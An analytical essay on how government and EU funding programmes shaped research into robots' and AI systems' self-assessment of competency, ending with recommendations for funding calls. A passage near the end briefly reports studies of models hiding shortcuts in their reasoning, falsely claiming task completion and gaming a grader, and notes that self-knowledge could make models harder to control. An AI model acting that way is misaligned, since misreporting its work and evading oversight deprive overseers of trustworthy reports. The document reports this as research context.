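A Department of Defense programme for university teams, which made 24 awards that year, funded SUCCESS. Aguirre (2018), writing for the University of Massachusetts Lowell, reports that the university received $1.2 million and partnered with Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young and Tufts. The researchers wanted robots to judge how well they could do a task, or explain why they couldn't finish it. Holly Yanco, who led the work at Lowell, complained that a robot could not decline one part of a job and offer to do another.

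In the planned physical tests, two Baxter robots, which are two-armed industrial machines, would assemble objects, solve problems and play games. In search tasks, a robot would move around obstacles or handle objects to find out what was hidden. The team also planned a database of robots' self-assessments, so that past performance could help predict future performance. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)* describes research there on judging from images whether a structure would stay up, and on expressing confidence as a range instead of a single value.

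The project produced much of this field's vocabulary. It also produced Norton and colleagues' metrics, the gearbox robot, the distinction between assessment before, during and after a task, and Gautam and colleagues' four levels of assessment. The Brigham Young group later developed assumption-alignment tracking. The project's measures suit the word "proficiency", which always refers to a particular task. They cover whether the robot finished, how long it took and how closely that matched its forecast.

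Aguirre describes the project's goal as developing "methods and metrics" and gives no level of accuracy that the robots had to reach. Norton and colleagues published their metrics in 2022, four years after the award. Developing metrics is a reasonable use of a grant in a new field, but the project could not use them as its target from the start because they did not exist yet.

### CAML and competency

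DARPA wanted operators to know which machine to use, and how closely to supervise it, as conditions changed. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), programme manager Jiangying Zhou imagines a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in these conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

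The example shows why a competency statement should include the amount of experience behind it. Suppose the first car was right 900 times out of 1,000 and the second 98 times out of 99. The 95% intervals for their true accuracy are then about 88–92% and 94.5% to nearly 100%. The second car is very probably better at recognising people, despite having less experience, provided that its 99 cases were as varied as the first car's 1,000. However, recognising people is only one part of driving, and neither car's statement gives the chance of arriving safely, which is what matters to the passenger.

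The transcribed DARPA call *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* divides the work into four technical areas. In the first, researchers would give a machine a memory of the conditions it had met, including some it had discovered for itself. In the second, the machine would summarise its behaviour as strategies, such as driving slowly on a dirt road. The third would combine the memory and the strategies into statements of competency that people could understand. The fourth was a demonstration on military equipment. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that DARPA planned three years of research followed by one year of demonstrations.

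DARPA encouraged small businesses, universities and first-time government contractors to apply. The four main contracts nevertheless went to established organisations: SRI International ($4.7 million), Raytheon BBN ($6 million), Teledyne Scientific & Imaging ($5.4 million) and BAE Systems ($4.9 million).

CAML came closer than SUCCESS to a shared standard of success. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA asked the contractors to specify metrics for four qualities. The table illustrates each quality with a hypothetical failure by a car that reports 90% accuracy on rainy nights.

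| Quality | Question | How the car could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that affects performance? | Glare from wet roads causes errors, but the car does not track glare |
| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each influence right? | The car expects rain to cost 5 percentage points, but it costs 15 |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of performance accurately? | The car achieves 80% |
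| Reliability | Does the machine keep to its stated level? | The camera wears and accuracy falls to 70%, but the car still states 90% |

These are good questions, but they do not yet amount to a test because the contractors specified the metrics, so two teams could both report high fidelity and mean different things. High fidelity is also weak evidence that a system can tell the tasks it will do well from those it will do badly. A car could state its average accuracy before every journey and never identify one it should not make. None of the four qualities covers whether operators made better decisions, although the programme aimed to improve teamwork between people and machines.

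The metrics applied only to machines that did not use their own competency reports to improve. This restriction makes sense, because a machine that acts on its assessments changes the performance it is predicting. Israelsen and colleagues also favour an external standard of competency, since a machine that sets its own standard can appear competent by lowering it.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022), from BAE Systems, shows what "competency" meant in practice. It describes a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles from images. An obstacle within 8 metres required the vehicle to manoeuvre. The researchers generated 80,000 images in a simulator, with conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. They then used a statistical method to group features that tend to occur together, and included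 measurements of the network's performance so that the groups would reflect the conditions that mattered to performance. The system could give a user an estimate of the network's likely competency in given conditions and suggest how to keep it reliable.

This work maps a network's strengths and weaknesses across conditions, whereas a block-arranging robot predicts whether it will finish its task. Such a map would help someone choose between machines, but its value depends on whether the simulated rain causes the same errors as real rain.

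DARPA's summary, *CAML*, marks the programme as complete but contains no test results, so outsiders can't judge from it whether the machines met the four standards or helped anyone on military equipment.

### Awareness Inside

In its *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, the European Innovation Council (EIC) noted an argument that people will not accept robots as trustworthy partners unless they can attribute some awareness and understanding to the robots. The EIC required every project to pursue three outcomes: a concept of awareness that applies beyond humans and suggests how to recognise or measure it, a demonstration of what awareness adds to a technology, and an approach to engineering awareness that includes ethics and regulation.

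Eight projects won funding. The table lists the grants recommended in the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*. The project descriptions come from *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), in which members of all eight projects explain their work.

| Project | Grant (€ million) | What awareness meant | Planned applications |
|---|---|---|---|
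| ASTOUND | 3.33 | A model of one's own attention and that of others | A chatbot |
| CAVAA | 3.96 | Sharpness of an inner scene that includes things not directly observed | Foraging and social robots, games, a health coach |
| EMERGE | 3.64 | A shared picture that emerges among simple agents | Soft robots, swarms, robots that work beside people |
| METATOOL | 3.99 | Understanding sensory information as it arrives, with monitoring of uncertainty | Robots that use and invent tools |
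| SUST(AI)N | 2.55 | Self-monitoring across connected devices | Buildings that respond to the mood of groups |
| SymAware | 3.98 | Knowledge of the situation, others' intentions, uncertainty and risk | City drones and self-driving vehicles |
| SYMBIOTIK | 3.99 | A latent property of a well-organised system | Data displays that adapt to the user |
| VALAWAI | 3.93 | A representation of the relevant values and norms | Medical protocols, social media, social robots |

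METATOOL came closest to self-assessment as roboticists use the term. Its researchers wanted a robot to choose or invent a tool based on both its progress on the task and its confidence. SUST(AI)N planned devices that would monitor and repair themselves. Most of the other projects dealt mainly with awareness of other things, such as another agent's intentions or a community's values. METATOOL received about 14% of the €29.4 million, so counting the whole sum as funding for self-assessment would greatly overstate that funding.

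Della Santina and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement. ASTOUND used "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" almost interchangeably, while EMERGE set awareness in opposition to consciousness. They value this variety but also see it as an obstacle to a common concept, and they present their overview partly as a step towards a shared language. While researchers do not know what they are looking for, funding eight different ideas may be wiser than choosing one too early. The drawback is that nobody can rank the results, because there is no common scale for comparing the awareness of a chatbot that holds a better conversation with that of a drone that avoids more collisions.

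The EIC required a "truly different quality" in performance, flexibility, reliability or user experience. It did not specify how large the difference had to be or what it should be measured against. A project could therefore succeed by making a device more pleasant to use, even if the device became no better at assessing itself. Some projects set themselves stricter tests. ASTOUND, for example, predicted that its design would unambiguously improve a chatbot's understanding of language, a claim an experiment could disprove.

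By early 2024, the projects had mostly produced components rather than evidence about awareness. SymAware had proposed a software architecture for groups of cooperating vehicles. SUST(AI)N had built a processor for its devices, developed ways for them to learn from one another and tried powering them with indoor light. These were early results from projects lasting up to four years, so they are a poor basis for judging the final return on the funding.

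### What the choice of word changed

The change from "proficiency" to "competency" seems to have mattered less than the labels suggest. SUCCESS, the project on proficiency, already had "competence" in its full name, "Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success". Conlon and colleagues wrote about "proficiency" when they tested whether a robot's reports improved people's decisions. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, which acknowledges DARPA funding, uses "competency" for a similar forecast of whether a vehicle will succeed. In both cases, researchers simulated a task, calculated the chance of a good outcome and compared it with what happened.

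The SUCCESS researchers usually began with one robot and one job, and measured whether the robot finished and how long it took. CAML's call put more weight on the conditions under which a trained system works, so BAE Systems tested its network in different weather and lighting. A complete self-assessment needs both. For example, a robot's forecast for one delivery should take account of the light in the corridor.

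The word "awareness" made a much larger difference. It attracted philosophers, neurologists and archaeologists as well as engineers, and led to tests on buildings and social media that have little to do with whether a machine can do its job. The eight projects had the same funder, deadline and rules, so those factors cannot explain why their measures differ so much. A more likely explanation is that the word let each team work on the problem it already cared about.

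Comparisons between the three programmes are less clear. The programme behind SUCCESS supports university teams, which tend to publish methods, while DARPA planned to end with demonstrations on military equipment. These differences would probably have led to different work even if all three funders had used the same word.

### DeepRAP in 2026

DeepRAP, the EIC's newest challenge in this area, aims to improve reasoning, planning and abstraction (forming general concepts from limited data). *DeepRAP*, its description in the EU's CORDIS research database, presents today's models as unreliable at logic and long-term planning. The challenge does not use the word "awareness", and the description does not name self-assessment as a goal.

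Some of DeepRAP's detailed requirements come close to requiring self-monitoring. *EIC Pathfinder Challenge DeepRAP* (Griffin, 2025), a briefing for British applicants, lists systems that handle uncertainty, evaluate risk, prepare fallback plans and revise their plans as the surroundings change. A robot that switches to a fallback plan needs some sign that the original plan is failing, and self-monitoring can provide one. But an engineer could instead have the robot make a new plan every ten seconds, or let a person decide when to switch. A project could therefore satisfy DeepRAP without measuring whether its system can predict its own failures.

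DeepRAP has a better plan for comparing results than Awareness Inside had. The winning teams will create a shared benchmark, with common tasks and an open evaluation platform, and may run joint pilots. Each project should also propose new ways to evaluate and certify reasoning and trustworthiness, and demonstrate a working system on complex real-world tasks. The plan's weakness is that teams will help design the benchmark after they have won funding, and their own systems will be tested on it. They have the right expertise, but they also have a reason to choose tasks that suit their methods.

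The selection process could also affect which ideas get funding. At least three experts score each proposal, which needs at least 4 out of 5 for excellence, 3.5 for impact and 3 for implementation. A committee then chooses a set of projects that covers all three abilities and a range of methods and applications. Griffin warns that a highly ranked proposal may be rejected if it has too little in common with the others. A team that wanted to work only on confidence estimates would have to present them as part of reasoning or planning.

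In the previous round, which covered four other subjects, the European Innovation Council (EIC) chose 30 of 647 eligible proposals, or 4.6%, according to its *EIC awards €118 million to 30 breakthrough research projects* (2026). Applications for DeepRAP, which offers grants of up to about €4 million per project, closed on 28 October 2026. If the EIC keeps to the five months it allowed for evaluation in 2021, applicants will hear in about March 2027.

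The guide on the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges 2026* page dates from November 2025, almost a year before the deadline. AI research moves fast enough that a list of things models cannot do may be out of date before the first project starts. But the question of whether a system knows what it cannot do will still apply to later systems.

### Other calls that mention the problem

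CORDIS's *Enhanced Learning Strategies for General Purpose AI*, a European call from 2025, states that current models often fail to recognise their own limitations and so give wrong answers to questions outside their knowledge. It sets out research areas on reasoning, continual learning, reinforcement learning, explanation and other combinations of learning methods, but none of these calls for a model that recognises its limitations. Applicants must use benchmarks and numerical indicators of progress, but they can choose indicators unrelated to this fault.

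The US National Science Foundation (NSF) treated unjustified confidence as a safety problem in its 2023 programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which includes among "silent failures" a system that reports such confidence when its inputs differ from its training data. The programme also sought better ways to monitor systems for unexpected hazards and behaviour after deployment. NSF offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

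NSF required every applicant to define safety precisely, state the assumptions about the environment on which that safety depends, and plan a rigorous test. It would return without review any proposal requesting more than $800,000 that did not include experiments on an actual learning system. The programme would count as a success if future developers could explain in ordinary language why their systems were safe in unpredictable surroundings and support that explanation with rigorous evidence. This standard is not numerical, but it is stricter than a promise of qualitative change because each developer must also meet a precise specification.

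A project could still win funding without studying confidence. According to the GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first year. NSF says that one of them, by Pennsylvania and Berkeley, aimed to use safety monitoring during operation to improve a system's design. Another, by researchers from Illinois and South Carolina, planned a system called "Data-enabled Simplex", which would let autonomous systems learn and adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. Both projects are close to self-monitoring, but neither summary mentions a machine's estimate of its own success.

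The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. In one item of *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, AISI seeks tests of how accurately models understand their own tendencies and circumstances, because this knowledge could make them harder to control. The agenda's discussion of confidence and metacognition, in *Cognitive Science*, is mostly about people. One question is whether developers could train models better by giving more weight to human ratings made with high confidence.

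DARPA funded work to improve machines' self-knowledge, while AISI wants to measure some kinds of self-knowledge because they could be dangerous. These aims are compatible if funders specify which kinds of self-knowledge they mean. For example, a programming agent that can predict that it will probably fail at a repair is useful to its supervisor, and it can make that prediction without information about how the supervisor monitors it.

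### How far the money steered the work

Funding acknowledgements provide the most direct evidence of influence. They connect the Office of Naval Research to Norton, Gautam and their colleagues, and all eight European grants to Della Santina and colleagues' overview. Some acknowledgements are less complete. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* thanks DARPA and cites a contract, but the contract has to be matched to a programme before CAML can be credited. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists CAML alongside other DARPA programmes on explainable AI, unfamiliar situations and machines that keep learning, any of which might support work on a system's limits.

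A grant acknowledged in a paper helped to pay for the work, but the idea may not have come from the funder. The central idea here is older than the programmes. Conlon and colleagues trace the framework behind the doughnut truck's confidence scores to work by Aitken in 2016, which built on earlier research into machine self-confidence. SUCCESS began in 2018 and CAML in 2019. The programmes probably expanded this existing line of research and gave it a vocabulary.

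The vocabulary has since spread to studies of language models. Yang and colleagues, who tested eight models in simulated homes in November 2026, list the Navy-funded metrics as their first reference and also cite Conlon and Israelsen. They score judgements before, during and after a task, as Norton and colleagues did. The 2018 grant could plausibly have influenced this experiment on current models, but the division is an obvious one, and Yang and colleagues might have arrived at it without the earlier work.

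Elsewhere in the research on language models, companies have had more influence than these calls. OpenAI developed confessions, Google analysed how pressure on written reasoning hid a model's shortcuts, and Anthropic publishes scores for false claims of completion. The study of whether o3 followed its grader depended on saved versions of the model from an OpenAI training run. Universities and independent researchers have also contributed a great deal, including the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, but most of their experiments use models that companies built. A count of authors' employers would therefore understate how much companies determine what researchers can study.

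Public and private money can also fund the same programme. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a total of £27 million for the Alignment Project, including £5.6 million (about 21%) from OpenAI. Its other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. This mix may not make the research any worse, but treating all of it as an effect of government funding would be misleading.

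Measuring the effect of a funding call requires knowing what the same researchers would have done without it. They might have found other money, studied the same problem more slowly or moved to a different subject. The history of one group of winners does not show which of these would have happened. Comparing the winners with researchers who never applied does not show it either, because applicants were probably already more interested in the subject.

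Unsuccessful applicants would provide a better comparison. AISI invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, which leaves 41 unfunded teams that were good enough to reach the final stage. Suppose that, five years later, 70% of the funded teams near the cut-off had published on their proposed subject, compared with 50% of the unfunded teams just below it. The 20-percentage-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of a grant's effect on a borderline team, but a very uncertain one, because so few teams would be near the cut-off. CAML had only four main contracts and SUCCESS was a single project, so neither could support such a comparison on its own.

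Even a good comparison of funded and rejected applicants would miss part of a call's influence. Some researchers change subject to apply, and they may stay with the new subject after being rejected. The grants would then look less effective, even though the call had influenced what both groups studied. Isolating the effect of a word such as "awareness" would be harder still, because a funder would have to issue similar calls with different wording to comparable groups of researchers.

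### What a good call would specify

Funders can write better calls without settling these questions. The programmes above suggest several requirements that would each correct a specific weakness.

1. Ask for self-assessment by name. The 2025 European call identified models that do not know their limitations and then left applicants free to ignore the problem. DeepRAP requires fallback plans, but not a measure of how well a system recognises that it needs one.
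2. Define the event, the time and the conditions. Under Awareness Inside, eight teams could pursue eight meanings of one word. A usable definition might be the chance, stated before departure, that a robot will deliver an undamaged bin within ten minutes under any of four kinds of lighting.
3. Fix the scores before choosing the winners, and have someone else mark the results. CAML's contractors specified their own metrics, and DeepRAP's winners will help to build their own benchmark. The scores should cover both calibration and discrimination.
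4. Name the baseline and the smallest improvement that counts. The EIC's "truly different quality" had neither. For an agent, the baseline could be a forecast based only on the step number, which has beaten agents' own statements in several tests. For a robot, it could be the average success rate in similar conditions.
5. Pay for enough trials. The second car in DARPA's example had fewer than 100. If a robot succeeds about 90% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 140 independent attempts to measure its success rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Four kinds of lighting would require about 560 attempts, or 93 hours of testing at ten minutes each.
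6. Test on real equipment, in conditions that the developers have not seen. BAE Systems' published test took place in a simulator, where the designers chose the weather. NSF's rule for its larger projects is a good model, and an evaluator could strengthen it by keeping some of the test conditions secret.
7. Measure what people do with the assessment. CAML's purpose was better teamwork, but its four qualities describe only the machine. A trial could compare operators who see the machine's reports with operators who see none, and count the failures and unnecessary interventions in each group.
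8. Publish the final results, including failures, and keep track of the strongest unfunded applicants. DARPA's summary of CAML has no results from which another funder could learn. Records of both groups would also make it possible to estimate what the next programme achieves.
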